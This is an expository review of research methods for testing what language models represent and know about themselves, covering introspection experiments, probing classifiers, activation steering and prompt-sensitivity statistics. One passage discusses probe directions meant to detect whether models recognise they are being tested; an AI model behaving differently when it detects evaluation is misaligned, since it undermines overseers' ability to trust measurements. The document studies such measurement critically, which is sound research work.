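The scores are imperfect measures too, and may reflect the mood a reply expresses rather than a separate internal state. Even so, Martorell and Bianchi argue that a rating is a poor measure if it doesn't track the mood of the model's last reply. They used only one wording per state and didn't let the models reason first, so other ways of asking might work better.

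### Evidence that models know something about themselves

The best-known positive evidence comes from *Looking Inward*, in which researchers trained models to predict properties of their own short answers. For example, if a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", and the researchers asked for the second character of its answer, the correct reply was "u". They also asked models whether their answer would be an even number, or whether they would choose the option that made more money. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

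"Looking Inward" (Binder et al., 2024) trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If only the examples mattered, the two should predict the first model equally well on new tasks. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't be due to one model being more capable. Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't help much, as its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

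The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training in self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the predictions had come from memorised facts about its old answers, they would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

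Song and colleagues object that the two models may have differed from the start, for instance in their training data. When they compared near-identical models on grammar, they found no self-advantage. But *Looking Inward* also found that models had little ability to predict their own behavior before being trained to do it, so finding no self-advantage in models without that training doesn't contradict its main result.

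Other experiments since 2025 change a model's activations without changing the text, then ask the model about the change. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave nine numbered sentences to OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They altered its activations on one sentence and asked which one it was. The model chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% expected from guessing. It was a base model, so it hadn't learned the skill from chatbot training.

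Nothing in the text revealed the answer, so the model couldn't have worked it out from a general picture of AI assistants and must have used information about its own processing. But the ability was fragile, and accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the change a few steps later in the calculation.

The task may also be easier than it sounds. Rubin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the activations, and it did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights. The change evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so a model could report where it is without having access to much else about itself. They also cite work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models could detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

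### Why the results differ

The successful reports mostly concern something the model computes while it answers. A model can correctly say that the second character of its answer would be "u" by working out "Fuji" internally and then reading off the letter. *Looking Inward* suggests this process, called self-simulation, as a possible mechanism. It would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer texts, such as the name of a story's main character. They would have to write much of the story to discover the name.

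If a model gives in to users more often on law than on physics, that difference in rates shows up only across many conversations. The model's weights produce the difference, but the model may have no record of it to use when it describes itself.

Blandfort and Pawar offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and their own training experiments fit it. They trained four models to predict features of their next answer, as in *Looking Inward*. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its direct self-reports and its measured rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They didn't report how well a different model would predict Llama after the same training, so their experiment reproduces the improvement from training but doesn't test whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself.

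They also trained models directly on rates, using questions the models could answer yes or no. In one version, the models learned how far their own rates differed from those of a typical model. The correlation between Llama's predictions of its tendency to say yes and its actual behaviour then rose from 0.47 to 0.84. The training did not produce broad improvements on the nine original evaluations. It also changed the behaviour the model was learning to predict, so after one round a model may partly describe how it behaved before the training.

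Self-simulation doesn't fully explain these results. When a model sees the exact test items, it could in principle simulate its answer to each one and average the results. Yet the correlation was only 0.24, and for Llama, training in self-prediction raised it only from 0.45 to 0.50. Some evaluations require more than simulating one answer, because the model has to predict a long exchange or judge whether its answer is correct. That could explain weak predictions on those evaluations, but not on the yes-or-no demographic decisions.

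The two studies agree on the one behaviour they both tested. In *Looking Inward*, Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer when a user questioned it, and was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time. Blandfort and Pawar likewise found that a model's own answers predict how often it gives in no better than general ones do.

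The disagreement is therefore mainly about short answers after special training. To settle it, researchers could train near-identical models on their own and each other's answers, and also have each model predict how AI models in general would answer. If each model still predicted its own answers best, differences in training data or ability would be much less likely to explain the result.

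## Can a model's internal activations settle the question?

Most of the tests so far depend on what a model writes or on the probabilities it gives to words. Both can mislead for reasons unrelated to categories, such as a preference for the letter "A". If a model is open, researchers can read its activations instead of its answers. This sometimes reveals what the answers don't show, as it did for the smallest models that Linhardt and colleagues tested.

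Llama-3-8B computes 4,096 numbers, called activations, for every token at each of its 32 layers. Researchers can train a classifier on some of these activations, study how they are arranged, or change them and see what the model writes. But the model computes them from a text that somebody chose. In "A robin is a kind of", the activations at "of" depend on every word up to that point, so the wording can affect them just as it affects the answer.

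### Training a classifier

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the difference between animals and tools. She runs the model on sentences about each, saves the activations at one layer, and labels them "animal" or "tool". She trains a probing classifier on most of the examples and tests it on the rest. The simplest kind is linear and computes

s = w · h + b

where h is the activation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The classifier's answer is "animal" if s is above 0.

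A high score may still reflect what the classifier has learned rather than the language model's own categories. Activations usually reveal which word the model has just processed, so a powerful enough classifier could score well by memorising which words name animals.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a classifier can memorise. They trained classifiers to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a classifier can do well on them only by memorising words. They call this a control task, and define selectivity as a classifier's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

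| Classifier | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three classifiers were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network could also learn nearly all the random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

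*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the best solution to the control task is pure memorisation. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that it is less clear how to build such a control for a property of a whole sentence.

A classifier can also seem to recognise hypernyms because it has memorised particular words. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from Ravichander and colleagues' study of plurals, in which a classifier used BERT's activations for two words to predict whether one was a hypernym of the other. Accuracy was above 90% when only the hypernym was new to the classifier, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new. The classifier had apparently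 learned facts about particular words, and very little about hypernymy that it could apply to others.

### Picking up a feature of the prompt

Labels create another problem if the aim is to discover what a model takes to be true, because researchers can only supply what they believe themselves. Burns and colleagues proposed a method without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the activations for both. They then trained a classifier p to make this total small:

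L = Σ [ (p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))² ]

The first term is small when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, and the second when the classifier is confident. Burns and colleagues hoped that few things other than knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any way of dividing the questions into two groups satisfies both terms equally well. For example, a classifier could assign 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" for every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the rest. Both terms would then be zero, even though the classifier's outputs would not depend on any fact about cats.

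They showed that this happens in practice with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The classifier was meant to detect whether each review was positive, and with ordinary prompts it did this well. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the trained classifiers instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

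The activations still contained the information about the reviews, since a classifier trained with correct labels continued to work. The method without labels had found the most prominent difference between the texts. When the researchers inserted the opinion of a character called Alice instead of a random word, the method found her opinion. They note that what it found may not have been an opinion, because the classifier could have been checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one at the end of the prompt.

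Those models are old, but a more recent method has a similar weakness. Several groups have tried to measure whether models recognise that they are being tested. The groups compute a direction as Martorell and Bianchi did for wellbeing, but use prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that resemble ordinary use. A model's score depends on how well the direction separates new prompts of the two kinds.

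There are many ways to announce an evaluation, and the method doesn't determine which one to use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six announcements and six framings that suggest ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Noël compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Directions from the same pair had a cosine of 0.9995 even when the tasks were different, but directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37.

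Some of those pairs still shared one framing. Noël's breakdown of the variation implies a cosine of about 0.27 for two directions that share neither framing. Random directions in a space this large typically have a cosine close to 0, so the framings had something in common, but most of each direction came from the particular wording.

The wording could also change whether larger models scored higher. In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, scores tended to rise with model size for 21 of the 36 pairs and to fall for the other 15. Two earlier studies had disagreed about the effect of size, and Noël found that a single design could produce either result.

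The usual test set added to the problem, because its evaluation prompts are multiple-choice questions and its ordinary prompts are real requests from users. A classifier that used only the words in each prompt separated the two kinds almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A direction that responds to words like "choices" could therefore score well even if it had nothing to do with being tested. These results don't show that models fail to recognise tests, and Noël's claim is only about the method.

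### Sentences that differ only in the concept

One remedy is to use pairs of texts with the same sort of sentence, where only one text contains the concept. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried this with ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

The examples were based on 30,000 short passages from old books, chosen without regard to these concepts. For each pair, GPT-4o imitated the structure of one passage twice, once with the concept and once without it. From a passage about wanting some girls to understand something, it wrote "I aim to reach a million followers this year" as an example of ambition and "I need the followers to see this" as the matching text without ambition. The prompts also changed the setting every five examples, for instance from sport to politics.

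GPT-4o didn't always produce what the prompt requested, so the researchers had it label every example in a separate step. They revised the labelling prompt until its labels agreed with people's more than 90% of the time on at least 360 examples. They kept only pairs with opposite labels, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by recognising the structure of the original passage.

Linear classifiers trained on Llama-3-8B's last layer recognised ambition with 92% accuracy. When the researchers randomised the labels or the input tokens during training, accuracy fell to about 50%. They also compressed the activations so that the classifier had 40 parameters instead of 4,096, and accuracy was still at least 75% in the three layers they tested. These checks make it unlikely that the classifier merely memorised the examples, but it may still have learned which words tend to go with ambition.

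Another result suggests that words account for much of its success. The researchers averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in a text, before the model had combined them. A classifier trained on these averages was right 87% of the time. Averaging ignores word order, so the classifier had little information beyond which words the text contained.

Abdelwahab and colleagues then used stories of 32 sentences in which only two expressed the concept. When the classifier used the activations at the latest word, its output rose during those two sentences and fell afterwards. This pattern disappeared when the classifier used activations averaged over the story so far. They conclude that the model does more than collect words, but averaging over a long story would dilute any signal, including one that came only from words. It would be fairer to compare the classifier with one that used only the words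 of the current sentence.

The researchers acknowledge that subtle clues may remain in their examples, and that they didn't systematically check whether each pair followed its original passage. All the training and test examples also came from the same model and prompts. Testing the classifier on texts that people wrote for other purposes would help show whether it had learned the concept of ambition.

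### How the concepts are arranged

In geometric analysis, researchers look for a pattern among many concepts at once. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) did this with 957 WordNet concepts in Google's Gemma, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They studied unembeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a model uses to turn its last activation into a score for each token. Unlike activations, unembeddings don't depend on a prompt.

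The researchers estimated a vector for each concept from the words that belong to it. If the model represents the hierarchy neatly, the vector for "bird" should consist of the vector for "animal" plus a second part, at right angles to it, that distinguishes birds from other animals. To test this, one can calculate

cos(v_bird − v_animal, v_animal)

which should be about 0. This isn't true of just any two vectors. If the vectors for "bird" and "animal" had the same length and were at right angles to each other, the result would be about −0.71.

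Park and colleagues found the predicted pattern. They also found that the members of a simple category form a simplex, a shape in which every corner is joined to every other. Four kinds of animal, for instance, would be the corners of a tetrahedron. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that both patterns occur almost everywhere, including places where they shouldn't.

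Even if the pattern is real, it may come from which words occur together. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, began by measuring how often pairs of words appear near each other, compared with what their separate frequencies would predict. This excess falls as the words get further apart in WordNet's hierarchy. For a small tree of organisms, they used the curve

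f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

where d is the number of steps between two words. "Bird" is one step from "animal", two from "fish" and four from "tree", so the curve gives about 0.57, 0.17 and 0.01.

They proved that vectors built from such a curve must separate the broadest groups first. After a first component that reflects only a word's level in the hierarchy, the next separates plants from animals, and the two after that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec and, to a large extent, in Gemma. Vectors built from the curve alone also came close to the right angles that Park and colleagues had reported. When they replaced each concept's parent with a random one, Nava and Wyart found that the right angles disappeared.

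The hierarchy in Gemma's vectors therefore doesn't show that the model has learned more than which words occur together. It doesn't rule this out either, because a model could learn a hierarchy from co-occurrence and then use it to reason about animals. Nava and Wyart also left out ambiguous words, and their proof covers word2vec-style vectors, not the training of a language model.

### Is there a pattern for hypernymy?

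If hypernymy has a consistent pattern, a classifier that has learned it from some pairs of words should recognise it in others. Cao and colleagues, whose first two members also led the comparison of people and models on six relations, tested this with words in real sentences. They used articles in which annotators had marked the meaning of each noun, and took the activations from the last layer of three models. For a pair of words w and v, their classifier computes a score for each relation r:

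z = eᵥᵥᵀ Wᵣ eᵥ

Here the first e is the activation for w, the last e is the activation for v, and Wᵣ is a table of weights that the classifier learns for that relation. The classifier outputs the relation with the highest score.

The design prevents several shortcuts. The test words never appear in training, and the two words of a pair always come from different sentences. The researchers also trained a classifier on random numbers and subtracted its score. The table shows the difference for hypernymy, which would be below 1 even for a perfect classifier.

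| Model | Recognising hypernymy | Also right when the words are swapped | Indirect pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| ModernBERT | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| FastText (one fixed vector per word) | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.06 |

The language models show a clearer pattern than FastText, but it is far from consistent. The last column covers pairs such as "robin" and "animal", which are linked through "bird". The classifier had seen only direct links in training. With Llama, its score stayed above 0.10 for pairs up to six steps apart but fell below zero at nine. A single rule for "more general than" shouldn't work less well as the distance grows.

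To measure the effect of context, the researchers removed either the word or its context and trained new classifiers. They masked the word or, for Llama, used the activation just before it. To remove the context, they altered the model's attention so that each word received information only from itself, or equally from every available word.

For Llama, removing the word lowered the hypernymy score by 0.17 on average, and removing the context lowered it by 0.06. The context mattered more for ModernBERT and LLaDA, where removing it lowered the score by 0.15 and 0.17 respectively, while removing the word lowered it by 0.11 and 0.12. This difference may be partly because ModernBERT and LLaDA use the words on both sides, while Llama uses only those before the word and so has less context to lose.

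These results don't contradict those of Park and colleagues, who averaged over the members of each category. An average can show a regular pattern even when individual pairs of words don't. A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the relation, since the classifier can detect only patterns that fit its formula.

### Putting activations into words

A classifier can output only the labels that a researcher gave it. Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this limit by having a model generate the description. The researcher runs the model on one text, copies an activation, and inserts it in place of a word's activation in a second prompt. The second prompt might contain a few repetitions, such as "cat → cat" and "hello → hello", followed by the word whose activation is replaced. The model continues the text, and the researcher reads the continuation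 as a description of the copied activation.

The second prompt is also a frame. A prompt built from repetitions favours a single word, while "is a kind of" favours a general noun, so the same activation might come out as "robin" with one and "bird" with the other. The model will also produce something when the slot holds nothing meaningful, as it did with Watkins's random points. Researchers therefore need null frames here too, as with ordinary completions. They can insert an activation from an unrelated text, or a random one, and see which descriptions still appear.

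Even an accurate description may not come from the activation alone. If the activation carries only the word "robin", the model can add "bird" while writing the description, even if it never used that category when it read the original text. One check is to give the describing model the original text without the activation. If its descriptions are just as good, the activation has revealed nothing that a reader couldn't have worked out from the text.

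### Changing an activation

Classifiers, geometry and descriptions can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. For that, researchers have to change the activations. They might first compute a direction v from the average activation for sentences about fish to the average for sentences about birds. While the model reads a new text, they replace its activation h with

h′ = h + αv

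where α sets the size of the change, and let the model continue. A negative α should make a bird more like a fish.

Nava and Wyart explain that, under Park and colleagues' theory, moving along such a direction should change which kind of animal the model represents without changing the probability that it represents an animal at all. If moving along it also made the text more cheerful, or made the model represent a hammer instead of a bird, the direction would not be specific to the difference between birds and fish.

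If the researcher looks only for the word "fish" in the output, a positive result may only mean that the direction made that word more likely. It would be better to ask the model where the animal lives or how it breathes, without using the words "bird" or "fish". A random direction of the same length is a useful comparison, because any large enough change can disturb what a model writes.

An effect on the output isn't enough by itself. Martorell and Bianchi could make a model's text sound happier or more focused by changing its activations, but the model's ratings of those states were hardly specific to the state being changed. A researcher can also push a model into behaviour that it would rarely produce on its own. It therefore helps to also remove the part of an activation that lies along v and check whether the model gets worse at telling birds from fish.

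The most convincing result would come from finding a direction in the model's activations with one set of prompts, then testing it on texts with different wording. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that separates birds from fish using "A robin is a kind of" and similar sentences. The same direction, unchanged, should separate them in stories, translations and descriptions that don't name the animal, and do so better than a classifier that uses only the words. Altering activations along it should also change the model's inferences about where an animal lives or what it eats, in texts that the researcher didn't use to find the direction.

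Noël, Nava and Wyart, and Abdelwahab and colleagues measured models without altering their activations, so their results can't show what the models use. If a direction did pass these tests, the model would be using the category, even if it had learned the category from word co-occurrence. A failure would be less informative, because the model might represent the same category in another way.

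## How can a study separate the concept from the wording?

Changing a model's activations requires an open model, but a researcher can learn a good deal from prompts alone by varying them systematically. Suppose she wants to know whether a chat model classes flags as concrete things. ChatGPT 3.5 gave conflicting answers about this, and she can't tell from a single question whether such a conflict comes from the wording, chance or the model's categories. Each of the five steps below rules out a different explanation for the answers.

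### State the claim

"The model understands concreteness" is too vague for any result to count against it. A testable version is that the model classes a flag as concrete and a promise as not concrete under most ways of asking, and draws the right conclusions about each. Before collecting answers, the researcher should write down which questions count as asking the same thing and what result would refute the claim.

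This rules out the possibility that she found the pattern by searching for it. Lin warns that models' answers are so easy to collect that a researcher can try dozens of prompts and settings and report only the combination that worked.

A study needs both items that fit the concept and items that don't, because otherwise a model that tends to say yes could seem to have the category. Lin gives an example from a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues, in which a version of Llama 2 beat both people and GPT-4 at a difficult test about social blunders. The model was biased towards saying that characters didn't know something, which happened to suit the test. When the researchers added stories implying that the character did know, the model didn't adjust its answers.

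### Sample the frames

The researcher then writes a long list of acceptable frames, such as "Is a flag a concrete thing?" and "Which is a flag, abstract or concrete?", and draws from it at random. The list should vary the order of the options, their labels and whether "yes" means concrete. If the answer stays the same across frames, no single phrase can have produced it. Random sampling doesn't remove a preference that every frame produces, so a null-frame correction is still useful.

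Much of the case for sampling comes from older models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between formats. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same format doesn't make a comparison fair.

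In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions given to models. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), they collected over 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks, and found that paraphrases changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. They recommend averaging over many prompts to measure robustness, and comparing models on their best prompts when building a product. The best prompt is a poor choice for studying categories, because it may score well only by favouring the answers the researcher expects.

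Testing more items doesn't make up for using only one prompt wording. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had language models judge which of two chatbot replies was better. He calculated 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and prompt, and checked how often they contained the average over three judges and five prompts. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained that average about as often as they should. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around one prompt's answer.

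### Change the item's name

| Version | Example | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "banner" | The answer depends on the word "flag" |
| Translation | "drapeau" | The answer depends on English phrases |
| Description | "a coloured cloth that hangs from a pole and stands for a country" | The answer depends on having a name at all |
| Invented word | "A tarvel is a dyed sheet that a village hangs up to stand for itself" | The model is repeating something it has read about flags |

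If the model gives the same answer to all four, an association with one word is unlikely to be the cause. But a description can give the answer away. "Cloth" suggests something concrete and "stands for" suggests something abstract, so the researcher should write several descriptions that emphasize different features.

The invented word needs a control too. Half the prompts could define a tarvel as a sheet and half as a kind of promise, and the answer should change with the definition. The prompts should also define a second invented word between that definition and the question, since the larger models in the experiment with "wugs" and "daxes" apparently gave the property to whichever animal came last.

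In a 2022 study by Cao and colleagues, BERT gave Beijing as the capital of China but Bangkok as the capital of Cathay, an old name for China. BERT may not have connected the rare name with the country, in which case the error would tell us little about its concept of a capital. Before counting different answers for synonyms as instability, a researcher should check separately that the model treats the synonyms as names for the same thing.

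### Repeat each prompt

The researcher must then run each prompt many times, each time in a new conversation, to measure how much of the variation is chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10% and 34% of the variation in models' output to random sampling. A researcher who takes only one answer from each prompt could easily mistake this random variation for an effect of wording.

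Setting the temperature to 0 is not a substitute. As Messing points out, it hides the model's uncertainty without removing it.

Repeating the same prompt can't replace testing different frames either. In an experiment in *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose 20 genes from the same data. Each prompt could give a highly stable list over repeated runs, but for some models, two prompts with similar meanings produced lists that barely overlapped.

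*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling noise separately from the effect of wording. It estimates the noise by running one prompt with ten random seeds, and the effect of wording by running 30 versions of the prompt at temperature 0. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers, the study records the noise as undefined, because recording it as zero would make a model that always refuses look perfectly consistent.

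### Test other behaviour

So far, the model may have learned only how people answer questions about concreteness. To rule that out, the researcher uses the model's classifications to predict its answers to new questions that don't mention the category, such as whether a tarvel could get wet or would add to the weight of a suitcase. A model that classes tarvels as concrete should answer yes to both, and it should answer no if the prompt describes a tarvel as a kind of promise.

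One way to separate the concept from the wording is to check whether a model's answers agree across different tasks. If the model is describing itself, a study can compare the description with the model's measured behaviour and, as a control, ask the same questions about a generic subject.

### Splitting up the variation

The answers now vary for several reasons at once. For item i, frame f and repetition r, we can write an answer y as

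yᵢ𝒻ᵣ = m + aᵢ + b𝒻 + cᵢ𝒻 + eᵢ𝒻ᵣ

Here m is the overall average, and a is the effect of the item, such as stones getting "concrete" more often than shadows. The frame effect, b, is how much a frame shifts every item. The interaction, c, is any further shift that the frame gives to a particular item, and e is sampling noise.

The table below gives invented probabilities of answering "concrete" for three items under three frames.

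| Item | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Flag | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shadow | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.533 |

To measure the total variation, subtract 0.533 from each of the nine probabilities, square the results and add them up. This gives 0.98. The parts due to items and frames come from the averages, multiplied by 3 because each average covers three cells:

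- Items: 3 × [(0.9 − 0.533)² + (0.5 − 0.533)² + (0.2 − 0.533)²] = 0.74
- Frames: 3 × [(0.7 − 0.533)² + (0.5 − 0.533)² + (0.4 − 0.533)²] = 0.14
- Interaction: 0.98 − 0.74 − 0.14 = 0.10

Items account for about 76% of the variation, frames for 14% and the interaction for 10%. The model's idea of concreteness seems stable for stones and shadows, but the flag goes from probably concrete under frame 1 to probably not concrete under frame 3. A researcher who reported only these shares might miss that change and conclude that the idea is stable in general. The flag's average doesn't show the change either, because an item that gets 0.5 under every frame has the same average of 0.5.

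The interaction doesn't identify the flag either. The stone contributes almost half of the 0.10 because its answer stays the same in every frame while the other items' answers change. Looking at each row separately is more useful. The squared distances from the row's average add up to 0.18 for the flag, 0.06 for the shadow and 0 for the stone.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting a strict and a best-case accuracy score along with the average over paraphrases. A researcher studying categories could similarly report how many frames put each item on the same side of 0.5, which would be three out of three for the stone and the shadow.

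If the probabilities come straight from the model, they contain no sampling noise. If the researcher estimated them by counting answers, some of the 0.10 is chance. Taking the table's figures as the true probabilities, the interaction that noise alone would add, on average, with n answers per cell is

(4/9) × Σ p(1 − p) / n = 0.56 / n

With ten answers per cell, this comes to about 0.06, over half the size of the interaction in the table. With 100, it is about 0.006. With only one, the data can't separate the interaction from random noise. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its comparison of models that score texts, where the leftover variation combines random noise with real differences in how particular models score particular texts.

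### How many frames are enough?

No single number of frames suits every item, because some items depend on the frame more than others. The flag's three probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the frames are a random sample, the standard error of the flag's average over V frames is 0.3/√V, which is 0.17 for three frames, 0.10 for nine and 0.05 for 36. One frame would be enough for the stone if the researcher knew in advance that it was so stable across frames. If the flag's true average is 0.5, more frames will only make the estimate more precise. To find out why the flag's category changes, the researcher has to look at what the frames that produce each category have in common.

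*AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how an assertive prompt affects models' answers, using three families of wordings. The effect was 42.5 points with one family, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with the third. The average is 30.4, and resampling the questions and wordings gives a range from 20.7 to 42.0. All three effects are positive, which is some evidence about the direction. But the study warns that three families are too few to treat the range as an estimate for wordings it didn't try.

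*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) added up to five paraphrases to each question, and the models kept giving answers they hadn't given before. The number of different answers can't fall as paraphrases are added, so a researcher should look for where it levels off.

Messing suggests running a small pilot study to estimate the size of each source of variation, and then calculating what a larger study should spend its budget on. Leaving out his terms for temperature and for differences between models, the variance of an average over N items, V frames and R repetitions is

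Var = σ²(item)/N + σ²(frame)/V + σ²(interaction)/(N × V) + σ²(noise)/(N × V × R)

More repetitions shrink only the last term. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, asking every question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as dividing the same number of calls the way the pilot recommended. That result is for an average over many items. For a claim about one item, such as the flag, N is 1 and the noise matters much more.

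Messing projected that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error of a safety test by 49%. Using five prompts and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at far greater cost. But most of the variation in this test came from the judges and very little from the prompts, so the result doesn't show that three prompts are enough for other tests.

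### Are newer models less sensitive?

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on ordinary exam questions and on altered versions of them. The table shows, for some of the models, the drop in accuracy from the most harmful alteration of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. "Padding" means adding characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt.

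| Model | Typos, spacing and similar changes | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Padding lowered the two commercial models' scores much less than the open models' scores, but typos lowered both groups' scores by about the same amount. Paraphrasing barely affected Claude Opus 4.5's score but lowered GPT-5's by nearly six points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that its standardised language may have made the questions easier. Reasoning before answering helped only a little, reducing Claude's average loss under the most harmful changes to words from 2.8 points to 2.4.

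They also calculated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers came from changes to the same question. The share was about half for most of the open models and over 25% for the two commercial ones. They ran each prompt once, so these figures include sampling noise and are upper limits.

Messing compared four careful wordings of MMLU prompts, with no typos, and found that wording accounted for only 2.7% of the error in the average score. This figure measures something different from Romanou and colleagues' figure. If one question goes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, the average stays the same, but Romanou and colleagues count both changes. Their measure is more relevant to studying categories, where the claim is usually about particular items.

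OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since. Exam questions also have agreed answers, and a model's answer about a borderline case such as a flag may well depend more on the wording.

### Music genres under 47 wordings

Some of a model's output is fairly stable. In *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method*, Rothenfusser and Blando (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to place 50 music genres on eight six-step scales, including energy, danceability and tempo. They used 47 wordings for every genre, such as "Play me jazz songs" and "I'm feeling jazz", and treated each reply as a point in an eight-dimensional space.

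The 47 wordings produced an average of only 12.5 different points per genre, out of about 1.7 million possible points. With every scale running from 0 to 1, two points for the same genre were 0.202 apart on average, compared with 1.079 for two random points. Samba's position hardly changed between wordings, while opera's changed the most.

Random points are easy to beat, because a model that put every genre in the same place would score a perfect 0. The comparison with Spotify's data on about 15 million songs is more informative. The model's average position for a genre was 0.46 from that genre's average position in the data, while randomly matched genres were 0.66 apart. A model that ignored the genre couldn't produce that difference, so GPT-4o-mini distinguished the genres in roughly the right way. Its positions were still further from Spotify's than from one another, so they were more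 consistent than accurate. Some of the error may come from Spotify's data, which assigned genres to artists rather than to individual songs.

Some of the remaining variation was systematic. A given wording tended to move neighbouring genres in the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.84, compared with 0.133 for a random baseline, but there was no such pattern across all genres. Rothenfusser and Blando asked each question only once, but independent noise wouldn't push similar genres the same way. The effect of the wording therefore depended on the genre. This is plausible because, as they suggest, "vibing with" classical music may mean something different from vibing with dubstep.

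The study leaves out several of the steps above. Every prompt used the same instruction, which named the eight scales, so the 47 wordings varied the request but not the way of measuring. The genres also kept their usual names. Describing samba without naming it would have been a harder test, and so would asking which of two genres is better to dance to.

### When a paraphrase changes the question

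One objection is that rewording a prompt may change the question, in which case the answer should change too. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) argues that prompts influence what a model takes its task to be. "Is a flag concrete?" could be about a piece of cloth, while "Is the French flag concrete?" could be about a design that thousands of pieces of cloth share. A person might reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second.

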